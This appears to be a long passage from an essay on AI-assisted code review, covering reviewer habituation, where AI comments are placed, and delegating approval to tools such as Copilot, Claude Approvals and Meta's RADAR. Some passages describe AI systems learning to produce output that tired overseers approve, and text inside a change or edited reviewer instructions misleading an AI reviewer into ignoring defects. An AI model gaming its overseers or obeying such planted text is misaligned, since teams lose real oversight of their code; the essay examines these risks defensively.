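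The gap may be due to narrowed attention, or the problems GPT-4 missed may have been the hardest ones, which people would also have missed on their own. One way to tell is to check how often the developers without AI found those problems. If they found them about half the time, the AI review changed what people noticed. A team faces the same uncertainty, since two reviewers who are good at the same things add little to each other even when both are attentive.

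### More code for each reviewer

A reviewer who weighs AI comments correctly may still not have time to read the rest of the code. He and colleagues found that the number of PRs per reviewer roughly doubled at the company that required its engineers to double their output. The median PR also grew from 35 changed lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026.

The median reviewer responded by approving roughly twice as many PRs without comment, while still leaving written comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period. Each reviewer may have had a limited capacity for detailed review and given most of the extra PRs only a quick approval. But the company's records do not show how closely anyone read the changes they approved.

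Reviewers did not seem to scrutinise AI-written PRs less than others. After the mandate, PRs with the company's AI label drew about 9% more human comments than unlabelled ones and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. He and colleagues compared PRs by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. This comparison cannot detect a general decline in scrutiny, because that would have affected both kinds of PR.

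Developers themselves report such a decline. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they review less thoroughly than they want to. This had become more common since AI-assisted programming for 47% and less common for 19%. Respondents also reported that review drained them more than before (56% agreed, 24% disagreed) and that they had less patience and focus for it (53% agreed, 19% disagreed). One interviewee, who felt expected to stay in full control, said that "a switch flipped" and they no longer had the patience to read line by line.

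In the same survey, 78% of respondents thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviewing. This seems to conflict with the answers above, but they could both be accurate. A reviewer with ten large PRs may do a better job with AI than without it, and still do a worse job than they did on three small PRs two years ago. Developers who used AI for review also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who did not, probably because those with the longest queues have the most reason to try it.

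Catching some of the defects that get through requires the kind of attention that a busy reviewer lacks. One developer described an AI-written fix to an email product that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after the merge. To find such a defect, a reviewer has to check what else depends on the changed lines.

Open-source projects face similar pressure. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 60.7% of respondents considered low-effort AI-generated PRs from newcomers at least a minor problem, including 25.9% who called them a major one. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines how people review such code, using AIDev, a large collection of PRs that coding agents submitted on GitHub. Of 33,596 agent-written PRs in popular repositories, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had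 comments only from AI, and people visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

This apparent widespread neglect is less alarming when compared with human-written PRs. In repositories that had both kinds, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written PRs and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Duma and colleagues also counted a PR as unreviewed if a person approved it without commenting.

The content of people's comments differed more. On agent-written PRs, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as requests to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written PRs. Excluding these and other automation commands, people left about 0.43 comments per agent-written PR and 0.74 per human-written one. AI reviewers may already have made some of the points that people would have made, and Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. But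 a team that counts every human comment as oversight will overestimate how much people are evaluating the code, because someone who has not read it may sensibly ask an agent to fix a failing test.

### Whether reviewers become less careful with experience

A reviewer's attention may also change over months of working with AI. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in the AIDev data from 2025. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written PRs and put each person's reviews in order, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

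The approval rate rose with experience, from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because it averages over the gradual trend. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words fell by 28%. The median time from opening a PR to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

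Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust, faced a growing backlog, or become habituated, approving out of habit after many uneventful reviews. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but still inspect the code as closely, whereas comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most.

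This argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but people mostly comment when they find something to say. If the agents' code had improved, reviewers would have approved more and commented less even if they had read every line. The longer delay does not settle the question, because it includes the hours when nobody was looking at the PR. Yu and colleagues did not measure reading time, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

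They argue more convincingly against the explanation that the agents improved in general. Approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, and the typical agent-written PR did not get smaller. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written PRs fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June while the rate for agent-written PRs rose, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

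Even so, justified trust could produce the same pattern without anyone having become careless. Each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and how to describe them, and so received better PRs as they gained experience. If projects gave agents the easier tasks, the PRs that people still wrote would have become harder to approve.

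In Zhong and colleagues' open-source data, human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-generated code than about code written by people. This suggests that reviewers had not stopped engaging with AI-generated code, although the extra rounds may also mean that the code needed more correction. The comparison does not show whether the same person's engagement declined over time.

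These 400 reviewers clearly approved more over time, but it is unclear whether the cause was habituation or justified trust. To find out, researchers would need to compare the share of earlier and later approvals that let defects through. If that share stayed the same or fell, the reviewers were right to approve more, but if it rose, they had become too trusting, however good the agents were on average.

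### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI erodes the abilities it requires. This would apply even to reviewers whose trust in the AI is justified. Supervising a system takes skill, alertness and an understanding of the situation, which people maintain by doing the work themselves. The more the system can do, the less practice they get. They are left mostly with routine approval, which is tiring and teaches them little. When a rare and difficult case comes up, they need the abilities they have been losing.

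For Tomas, this could mean that he stops looking for date errors because the AI reviewer reliably finds them. After a year, he is slower to recognise one. Then a change arrives in which the error depends on a promise the marketing department made, which the AI reviewer has no information about. Tomas has the information he needs to catch the mistake, but he is out of practice at looking for such errors.

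Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers may approve whatever sounds fluent and confident. If developers of AI systems train on those approvals as a sign of success, the systems may learn to produce output that is easy to approve, which weakens oversight further. Something similar could happen with review comments, since Anthropic uses developers' ratings to tune its AI reviewer. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not demonstrate it in a working system.

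Evidence for the claim that overseeing AI weakens people's abilities includes research on automation, self-reports by programmers who find it hard to stay engaged, and early findings that people who wrote essays with AI showed reduced brain connectivity. In an example closer to code review, some experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field for relying mostly on conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Proving that oversight weakens code reviewers' abilities would require testing the same people's unaided reviewing over a year or more and comparing them with colleagues who used less AI.

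Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is working. This reply is less convincing for an AI reviewer that only comments, because Tomas can evaluate its comments at his own pace before anything happens, much as he would a list of search results. The reply applies better to AI reviewers that approve or merge changes.

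Perhaps the best reply to the whole argument is that a team needs the person and the AI to review well together, even if the person is less sharp than before. If the AI reviewer in the example with 100 defects improves until it finds 80 of them, and the person becomes so inattentive that they find only 20% of the rest, the total is still 84. It was 80 when the AI found 50 and the person was fully attentive. The person may also have shifted their attention to other useful things. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed.

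This reply works only if the defects the AI misses are no worse than the ones it finds. An AI reviewer is most likely to miss defects that depend on information outside the code, and some of these could be the most expensive. The team also has to know how good its AI reviewer is. If the team believes the AI finds 80 of 100 defects but it finds only 50, and the human reviewer has come to find only 20% of the rest, together they find 60, the same number the human used to find alone.

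## Placing AI comments before, beside or after human review

Seeing the AI comments earlier or later can affect how much of the other code a reviewer reads, how many problems are left for them to find, and what they still have to discuss with the author. Teams can choose from six main arrangements, and many combine several.

| Arrangement | Who sees the AI output first | What the colleague has seen before judging the change | Who answers for the comment |
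|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-review | The author | The corrected code | The author answers for the code; there is no posted comment |
| Public AI comments | Everyone | The code and the AI comments | Nobody, until a person endorses it |
| Signed drafts | The reviewer | The code and the AI drafts | The reviewer who submits it |
| Answers on request | The reviewer who asks | The code and the answers | The reviewer, for anything they post |
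| AI after the human | The reviewer, once they have a view | The code only | The reviewer, for anything they add |
| AI rewording | The colleague who wrote the comment | The code only | That colleague |

### What reviewers want help with

The broadest evidence comes from Newman and colleagues. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of active reviewers in July and August 2026. About 9% of the 28,130 people they emailed gave usable answers. The paper does not name the developers' company, but all four authors worked at Microsoft, Newman as an intern.

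Most respondents felt that their role had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a PR addresses the right problem (15% disagreed). Interviewees said this was because AI clears up small errors, which frees people to think about larger questions, and because there is too much code to read line by line. Some design discussions have also moved into the review itself, as 44% said authors discuss design with them less in advance (20% disagreed). AI makes it quick to build a design and see how it looks, so the reviewer may first hear of it when the PR arrives.

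Most respondents (62%) said they had difficulty keeping up with reviews, while 18% disagreed. At least half the time, 47% encountered PRs that were too large, and 60% encountered them more often than before AI-assisted programming. Pressure to review faster had become more common for 42% and less common for 13%. Code that looks correct but is subtly wrong had become more common for 40% and less common for 26%. But PR descriptions that lacked necessary context had become less common for 47% and more common for 20%.

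Reviewers use AI for more than writing comments. Of those asked, 79% use it to understand a PR, 67% to discuss and refine comments, 34% to check whether authors have dealt with earlier comments, and 25% to decide which parts of a PR deserve attention. A team that thinks it has chosen one arrangement may have several in use, because its members also consult AI privately.

The most common complaint about AI review was that it missed important issues, which 54% of respondents experienced at least half the time. Almost as many (53%) found the comments too long or complex. Smaller shares said that authors often did not engage with the comments (45%), that many comments were not worth leaving (42%), and that comments were often hard or slow to verify (28%). After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that they had not looked closely enough themselves.

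Respondents thought AI had made their reviewing better and faster (68% said faster, 11% slower). But Newman and colleagues found that people who used or encountered AI review more did not report less difficulty keeping up, on any of the four measures of use or exposure. Both results can be true if the number of PRs grows faster than the time per review falls. The comparison can't show what would happen without AI, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, but it suggests that a team should not expect an AI reviewer to clear its queue.

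### Pre-review by the author

In pre-review, the author checks the change, usually with an AI reviewer, before asking a colleague to review it. Priya would learn about the time-zone error in private and fix it before Tomas read the code.

Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues ranked this arrangement highest among strategies for using AI in review. Some 69% had used it or seen it used, and a statistical model of their preferences estimated a 29% chance of it being ranked first. Having the AI make several passes over a PR came next at 20%, followed by giving it written team instructions and giving it access to more code or documentation, at 11% each.

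In a separate question about workflows and organisation, 27% of respondents put an expected self-review, with or without AI, among their two most helpful strategies. Telling reviewers more about the author's intent was chosen by 26%, better documentation of unwritten knowledge by 19%, encouragement from management by 16%, and a rule that PRs must be ready before anyone requests a review by 15%. For managing their own attention, respondents gave similar ratings to being selective within a PR and setting aside more time.

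These figures are opinions about what helps. Newman and colleagues did not measure whether teams with pre-review find more defects or spend less time, and they warn against treating reported helpfulness as proof. Respondents answered as reviewers, so they had reason to like pre-review, which moves work from reviewers to code authors. The percentages also depend on how many people have tried each strategy. Training and knowledge-sharing sessions scored only 10%, but just 12% had used them or seen them used, so most people with experience of them may have found them helpful.

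In *How Tag1 Reviews Code with AI*, Chaix (2026), an engineer at the software consultancy Tag1, describes pre-reviewing his own code. He runs several AI agents on it and deals with their findings before asking a person to look, because a careful reviewer's attention is scarce. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, argues that leaving this work to a bot on the open pull request causes delay and context switching. Colleagues who get the notification may start reading code that the author is about to change.

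Bakker also wants authors to tell colleagues what they need help with. An author might ask for a better name for a new interface, or whether anyone can see how a changed default setting could fail. Such questions are quick to answer and involve people in the decisions that matter. But an author can only ask about risks they have noticed. Priya would not have asked Tomas whether the billing module already had a suitable function, since she didn't know it might. Bakker would merge many PRs without further review if they raise no questions, so nobody else would have the chance to notice such things.

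Pre-review probably steers the colleague's attention less than public comments do, because there are no AI comments on the page. The colleague may still read less carefully if they assume the AI has caught everything. They also don't see the mistakes that were corrected before their review. If Priya makes the same time-zone error every week and the AI corrects it each time, her colleague Tomas never finds out that she could use an explanation.

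A team also has to know whether authors run the AI review first. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he asks everyone to run the team's review agent before creating a PR, then asks the AI the same question on the PR to check whether they did.

### AI comments on the open pull request

In the most familiar arrangement, a bot posts its comments on the PR for everyone to see. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025), the company's own assistant was supporting over 90% of the company's PRs by July 2025, or more than 600,000 a month.

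Alami and colleagues recommend a version of this, which they call AI-primed review. The AI makes a first pass to find errors, then colleagues focus on context, design trade-offs, team standards and a shared understanding of the code. Pre-review also fits this description if the first pass happens before the author opens the PR. Many of the engineers they interviewed saw AI as a first step, after which colleagues would supply context and shared accountability, but the researchers did not test the arrangement.

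A bot that reviews every PR reaches people who would never run a private check. Chaix built Tag1's second tool for this reason, after finding that his own private checks covered only the code he wrote with an AI assistant. The bot's comments and any replies also stay on record, so the rest of the team can learn from them.

Mistakes are also public. Chaix's bot once objected to a PR that updated a software package to a new version. The model had been trained before that version's release, so the bot reported that the version did not exist, rated the problem as severe and requested changes to a valid PR. Chaix restricted the kinds of comment the bot could make about versions and had it check the official package registry before reporting a version as missing. PR authors can also dismiss a false alarm by its number, and it stays dismissed when they upload new edits.

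No one is responsible for a public AI comment until a person takes it up. One developer told Newman and colleagues that running an AI review on someone else's PR would make them responsible for verifying everything in it, whereas the reviewer had to deal with comments from the bot. Another said that authors who see an AI review may conclude that no human has looked at the PR. Some reviewers therefore add a note saying they read the code themselves.

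The topics an AI reviewer comments on most also affect what human reviewers see first. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, used a language model to classify 2,000 comments by Meta's AI reviewer. About 31% concerned best practices and standards, 26% correctness and 2% security, compared with 7%, 44% and 19% of human comments. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human comments had all led to code changes, while the AI comments included ones that engineers ignored. The AI comments that engineers acted on covered nearly the same mix of topics as the human ones, but a reviewer who opens a PR sees the ignored comments too. If AI comments draw attention to the places they mention, as the experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggests, many comments about conventions could draw attention away from security.

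Comments can also make a file look well examined when it isn't, because teams often treat visible comments as a sign of careful review. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) tracked bugs that escaped review and that developers fixed later. Files with comments did not necessarily have fewer such bugs.

Newman and colleagues suggest assigning a reviewer only after the author has dealt with the AI comments and the PR is ready to merge. One of their interviewees called it a wasted step to review code that the author will revise ten times in response to AI comments. Assigning the reviewer late saves colleagues' time, much as pre-review does, and keeps a record they can consult.

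### Drafts that a reviewer edits and signs

GitHub and GitLab let reviewers draft comments that nobody else can see until they submit the review. *Human in the Middle*, a guide by Andrews that Tag1 published in September 2026, explains how to have an AI write its comments as these drafts. Andrews, who runs Tag1, recommends this for reviews that go out under a person's name, especially when a client is paying for someone to check new code before it reaches a live website.

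Suppose Tomas uses this method on Priya's PR. He gives an AI agent access to his GitHub account and asks it to read the whole change, comment only on real problems with correctness, security or performance, and label each comment by importance. The comments appear to him as a draft of his own review. He deletes those that don't matter, rewrites others and adds his point about the billing function. He can ask the AI whether he has misjudged or missed anything. When he presses submit, Priya receives one review from Tomas, and he can explain every line of it.

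Drafts protect authors from the many trivial comments a bot can produce, because the reviewer does the filtering that authors would otherwise have to do. One developer told Newman and colleagues about the embarrassment of having an agent "shotgun blast" somebody's PR on their behalf with comments that might not have been legitimate. Priya also has a colleague who is responsible for every comment she receives.

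Checking the AI's draft comments is extra work for the reviewer, and the drafts can steer his attention as much as public comments can. Someone who deletes three comments and approves seventeen has checked what the AI wrote but may not have read anything else, and no one can tell from his sign-off whether he did. Andrews writes that AI cannot identify which of its twenty comments matter, so the method depends on a reviewer who knows the code well enough to choose.

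The tools Andrews describes also have a technical weakness, because they let the agent submit a review as well as draft one, and the example instructions simply tell it not to submit. A team that relies on signatures might prefer a tool that cannot submit. The team could also disclose the AI's part, as Andrews does in an example that labels the review a first pass by Claude, edited by Jeremy.

### An overview first or answers on request

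An AI reviewer can also help a person understand a change without writing comments for its author. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues compared two ways of doing this at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. They first interviewed seven employees, who described long waits, large PRs that nobody dared to review, missing context, and disruption to their other work. None of the seven used AI in formal review.

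The researchers then built a chat assistant on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it access to the PR, the project's code and the ticket explaining the change's purpose. Ten employees, four from the team that owned the code and six from other teams, each reviewed two real PRs of similar size. For one PR, the assistant began with a summary of the changes and a list of possible concerns, and the reviewer could ask follow-up questions. For the other, the assistant only answered the reviewer's questions. The researchers added this second version partly because of the evidence that highlighted lines can make reviewers miss other areas. They varied which PR went with which version.

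Participants generally preferred to have the overview first, especially for large PRs and unfamiliar code. Several thought it would help newcomers. One would let the AI do most of the work on a small, low-risk change. Participants were more likely to want answers on request when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in full control. One worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Another saw little harm in the tool as long as people could opt out.

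The experiment recorded participants' preferences. It did not count the defects they found or compare the quality of their reviews, and ten volunteers from one company are too few to settle which version suits most developers. In their thesis about the same work, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson (2025) describe the results as promising directions rather than definitive practices.

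The preferred version also combined a summary of the changes with a list of suspected problems. The researchers encouraged people using the silent version to ask specific questions instead of requesting a summary. People may therefore have preferred the other version for its summary, which a team could offer while holding back the list of problems. Even a plain summary leaves things out, but it doesn't direct the reviewer to suspected defects.

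People who don't know the code benefit most from an overview but are also the least able to notice its mistakes. One participant expected it to help most with colleagues who usually skim a PR and write that it looks good. An overview might give them something to think about, or it might make skimming feel sufficient.

When the AI answers on request, the reviewer chooses where to look and posts any resulting comment personally. This could increase or reduce the reviewer's contact with the author. If Tomas asks the AI why Priya compared the dates as she did, he gets a plausible answer in seconds but does not find out whether it was her reason, and she does not have to explain her choice.

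### Showing intent, drift and places to look

Meta has gone further in changing what people see. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that lines of code per PR merged by a person there grew by 105.9% in a year, while the share of PRs that got a timely review fell. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes a related problem in which reading a large AI-written change file by file hides the purpose of the whole change.

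The system described by Maddila and colleagues, called ARCTIC, produces three things for people to look at before or beside the code:

- *Intent* is a statement of why the author wanted the change. The system infers it from the author's conversation with the coding agent, the PR's description and linked documents, without looking at the code.
- *Drift* is a score from 0 to 100 for how far the code departs from that intent. A model describes in plain language what the code changes do, without seeing the PR's description, and another compares this account with the intent. The score rises if the agent did not do what the author asked or made harmful changes that nobody requested.
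- *Spotlight* is a short, ranked list of the places in the code that most need human attention, with reasons.

If Priya had asked a coding agent to refuse expired discount codes and it had also deleted them from the database, a high drift score could alert her before Tomas saw the PR. The score would not detect a conflict with the marketing department's promise of a week's grace, because the code would do exactly what she asked and the mistake would be in her request.

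The intent statements seem fairly accurate. Engineers who rated them gave 101 thumbs up and 11 thumbs down. In 118 test cases, the drift score worked well for identifying changes that were very well or very badly aligned, but poorly for distinguishing moderate from significant drift.

Maddila and colleagues also compared successive versions of 193 PRs to see whether the score changed what authors did. Drift generally fell between versions, and it fell by 5.76 points more when authors had seen the score. These authors had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful anyway. One statistical test found a significant difference, but another narrowly missed significance. The study measured improvement with the same score, so the comparison does not show that the code had fewer defects.

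Spotlight is the least reliable part. In a test on 208 PRs with a known problem, at least one of its top five locations matched a real defect in only about 10% of the PRs, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Spotlight flagged 58% of these PRs as needing a comment, while the existing reviewer flagged 24%. But the published figures imply that Spotlight also flagged about 38% of the clean PRs, compared with about 5% for the existing reviewer, so part of the gain came from flagging more PRs of every kind. The test may be somewhat harsh, because it counted only problems that human reviewers had raised, and Spotlight could have found others.

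When drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing, authors at Meta can attest that a PR is correct and, in some cases, merge it without waiting for a colleague. The lack of findings is weak support for this, because Spotlight also found nothing in about 42% of PRs with a known problem. Meta has attributed no defects to PRs reviewed this way, but it reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard PRs.

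Showing a reviewer intent and drift may be safer than showing a list of places to check, because intent and drift raise questions about the whole change. They also suit the work that reviewers say they now do. A list saves more time, but reviewers may skip the code it leaves out, and the time saved isn't worth that risk while the list usually points to the wrong places.

### AI after the human has judged

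One participant at WirelessCar proposed asking the assistant for a summary, looking for issues alone, and then asking the assistant whether there were any more. In a stricter version, the reviewer sees no AI output until they have written down their comments and a provisional decision. The AI then lists what it found, and the reviewer adds anything that is correct.

When AI comments appear after human review, the reviewer first reads the code without them. Tomas would read all fifteen lines, notice the duplicated function and perhaps miss the time-zone error, which the AI would then point out. He would keep practising the skills he needs to judge AI comments. The team would also have a record of what he noticed on his own, which it doesn't get when AI comments are visible from the start.

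However, he would spend time finding and describing errors that Priya could have fixed before he looked. Checking the AI's additions would take more time, and if they led to large edits, he would have to read the PR again. A reviewer with a long queue may be tempted to write "looks fine" just to unlock the AI comments. Some people might also review less carefully if they know a second check is coming.

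### AI rewording a colleague's comment

Alami and colleagues call their other proposal AI-mediated review. A human reviewer judges the code, and AI rephrases, structures and softens the reviewer's comment before the code's author reads it. Because AI doesn't assess the code, no AI findings steer anyone's attention, but the reviewer also saves no time reading the code.

When a tool rewords a colleague's comment, the colleague needs to see the new wording before it is posted. Suppose Tomas writes, "This will charge people the wrong price. Don't merge it." A politer version that asks Priya to consider whether pricing might be affected would turn a firm objection into a suggestion. If the tool posted it without asking him, he would be answerable for a comment he had not made. Harshness also sometimes reveals a conflict that the team ought to deal with.

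Alami and colleagues did not test rewording comments. One of their participants said that written feedback often sounds harsher than it would in conversation, and that talking had shown there was no ill will. A reworded comment might make that conversation easier to start, or make it seem unnecessary.

### Saving time or protecting independent judgement

If the AI comments before human review, its comments can get problems fixed before they take up a reviewer's time. If it comments afterward, the reviewer can form a view that the AI has not influenced. These aims conflict because an AI comment that saves the reviewer from searching for a problem also influences where they look.

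It is unclear how serious this conflict is. Tufano and colleagues found that reviewers who started from an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned, but found no fewer of the planted problems. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (*Primers or Reminders?*, 2020) found that existing comments about one type of bug did not make reviewers less likely to detect other types. But people wrote those comments, and a reviewer may treat a few remarks from a colleague differently from what looks like a complete review.

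In the study by Newman and colleagues, developers reported helpful strategies for dealing with AI comments that were imprecise, badly presented or ignored, but none for avoiding overreliance on AI. Some interviewees avoided AI review agents because they feared losing their understanding of the code.

Pre-review eases the conflict because it steers the author's attention but mostly not the colleague's. A team could strengthen it by asking authors to list the AI findings they dismissed, with reasons, and hiding the list until the colleague has commented. Tomas would then read the corrected code with a fresh eye and afterwards check whether Priya was right to dismiss any findings. This takes less effort than having him find everything himself, though he still has to read the whole change. A team could also vary the order by risk and reserve fully unaided readings for changes such as those to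 payments.

To determine which order is better, researchers would have to randomly assign similar PRs to different arrangements and count the serious defects that nobody caught. They would also need to measure the total time authors and reviewers spend, since pre-review can look efficient if nobody counts the author's time. The most informative figure would be the percentage of the AI's missed problems that people found under each arrangement. Conversations between colleagues and their later knowledge of the code also matter, but could take months to change.

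Suppose such a trial found that an unaided first reading takes 15 minutes longer per PR and prevents one extra serious defect in every 50 PRs. Preventing each defect would then take 12.5 extra hours of reviewing. Researchers would need roughly 1,100 PRs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference if serious defects got through in 4% of PRs under one arrangement and 2% under the other. Microsoft's assistant handles that many in a couple of hours, but a team of ten might need a year or would have to pool its results with other teams.

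## Who may approve and merge a change

After deciding when its AI reviewer comments, a team must decide whether the AI can also control which changes merge. The AI's comments are only advice if people can merge without addressing them. The AI has authority if its open findings block a merge or if its approval can replace a colleague's. Wrongly blocked changes are easier to notice than wrongly approved ones. If the AI wrongly blocks Priya's discount-code fix, she sees the delay and can ask a person to overrule it, but if it wrongly approves the fix, nobody has a reason to look again until a customer complains.

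### How platforms enforce approval

GitHub can require approval before a merge only if the team has protected the branch. A branch is one line of a project's history, and teams usually protect the main one, from which they release their software. GitHub then blocks merges that break the team's rules, which can require a minimum number of approvals, passing tests or the approval of a code owner. Code owners are the people a team lists as responsible for particular files, so a change to the billing module might need approval from someone on the billing team. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. A team can let administrators bypass its rules, and GitHub counts an approval whether or not the approver read the code.

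Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, could at first only comment on pull requests (PRs). Since 1 September 2026, it has also been able to approve them, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the PR is ready to approve, but only an actual approval counts toward the merge rules. Administrators have to enable Copilot's approvals and can limit them to certain file paths. If the author pushes edits after Copilot approves a PR, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

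Turning on this feature can weaken an existing approval rule. Suppose Priya's team requires one approval so that a colleague reads every change. If an administrator lets Copilot approve changes to the checkout code, Copilot's approval can satisfy the rule without a colleague reading the change. The team could keep human review by requiring two approvals, limiting Copilot's approvals to files such as documentation, or requiring a code owner's approval for the checkout code.

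The change also matters to people who never write code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, thinks GitHub built the feature better than the headline suggests, but advises teams to talk to someone outside the development team before switching it on. The reason is that a company may have told customers or auditors that it follows the four-eyes principle, the rule that two people should check an important decision, and may be relying on GitHub's approval rule to enforce it.

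The same AI product can also write a change and review it. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot can now automatically review pull requests that bots open, including those from Copilot's own coding agent. A team that uses both features should check whether Copilot could supply the only approval required for a change it wrote.

### What a team can delegate to Claude Ship

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it wrote that approving a PR was "still a human call". Eight months later it released a product that can approve some PRs. *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 23 November, describes the product's three agents. Code Review still finds problems. PR Steward tries to fix them, along with failing tests, merge conflicts and issues colleagues have raised. After each push it posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it,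 and a developer can tell it to stop. Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge. Claude Approvals can approve routine changes if the team's written policy allows it. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are in beta.

The policy is a file in the repository, and Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Approvals*, explains how to write one. Each rule names some files and sets how many people must approve a change to them and whether Claude may approve it. For example, a change to billing code might need approval from two people, and a change to test data from one person once Code Review has passed. If several rules apply, the strictest wins. A rule can also depend on facts about the PR, such as its length or author, or on a classifier, which here means a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so an author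 cannot loosen the rules for a PR by editing the policy in that PR.

The numbers in the policy are easy to misread, because the author can count as one of the required people. If the rule for the checkout asks for two people, Priya and Tomas are enough. If it asks for one, Priya is enough on her own. If it asks for none, a change that a bot wrote can merge without anyone having looked at it. Anthropic lists other ways in which a PR can merge when nobody but its author has seen it:

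- The team has not made the Claude Approvals check a required check in GitHub, so the check reports a missing approval but does not block the merge.
- GitHub requires one approval, and Claude's approval fills that place.
- The policy lets Claude approve but does not require Code Review to pass first, so Claude may approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

The last case shows that a change can be approved without being reviewed, because permission to approve does not start a review. A team that assumes it does may have an approval on record for a change that was never examined. Anthropic provides an observe mode, in which the check reports what the policy would decide without enforcing it. A team can compare those decisions with what its reviewers do before it delegates anything. The team also needs to control who edits the policy, because once the setup is in place, anyone who can merge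 a policy file into the default branch can turn Claude Approvals on. An owner of the company's Claude account can turn it off for everyone.

*Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026), an engineer's assessment of the product, calls the idea sound but faults the permissive starter policy for leaving the files that steer a team's agents unguarded. Those files deserve more protection than most code because a line added to the AI reviewer's standing instructions could make it ignore a class of defect in every later PR, while the edit would look like a harmless change to a text file. Text inside any change can also mislead an AI reviewer, which is a reason not to make its approval the only barrier to merging.

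Mawer also proposes that classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. If a classifier wrongly adds Tomas to a PR, it wastes some of his time and he can report the mistake, but if it wrongly removes him, the team loses the person most likely to notice the error. However, this policy can't reduce the number of reviews below the team's starting minimum, so it offers little relief to a team whose reviewers already can't keep up.

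### How RADAR selects changes to merge

Meta has delegated approval on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves and merges some changes without human review and sends the rest to people.

RADAR first sorts changes by source. Some come from scripts that make the same fully specified edit in many places, such as updating calls to a function after its name changes. Meta approves each script once, and its changes then skip the AI reviewer. Bulk edits generated by a language model can differ from place to place, so RADAR examines each one. Meta also has a coding agent called RACER, which works from runbooks, standing prompts for one type of task such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in the live service)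 in the past 60 days, people rarely rejected or reverted them, and enough of them merged to judge by. Each runbook also has a daily cap, between 10 and 2,000 changes, so that no single runbook overloads the system.

For changes that people write, RADAR checks the author instead. Authors need a suitable role or a record of more than ten changes in the past year, and they must belong to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when a service fails. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.

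RADAR does not approve changes to open-source code, to code that requires additional reviews, or to code that falls under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting. For changes written by people, it also excludes drafts, changes that someone has already rejected, and changes that involve certain sensitive files or phrases.

A machine-learning model then gives the change a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. The threshold depends on the source:

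| Source of the change | Default risk threshold | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Approved fixed script | None | Once, for the script |
| RACER runbook on Meta's approved list | Safest 50% | None, but a person can reject the change before it merges |
| Other AI sources | Safest 20% | None, but a person can reject the change before it merges |
| Person | Safest 5% | After the merge, or none if the change meets stricter criteria |

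People face the strictest threshold because a person's change could do anything, while a runbook repeats one narrow task and has a track record at it. Organisations within Meta can choose their own thresholds, and one has set its threshold for bots so loosely that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer alone.

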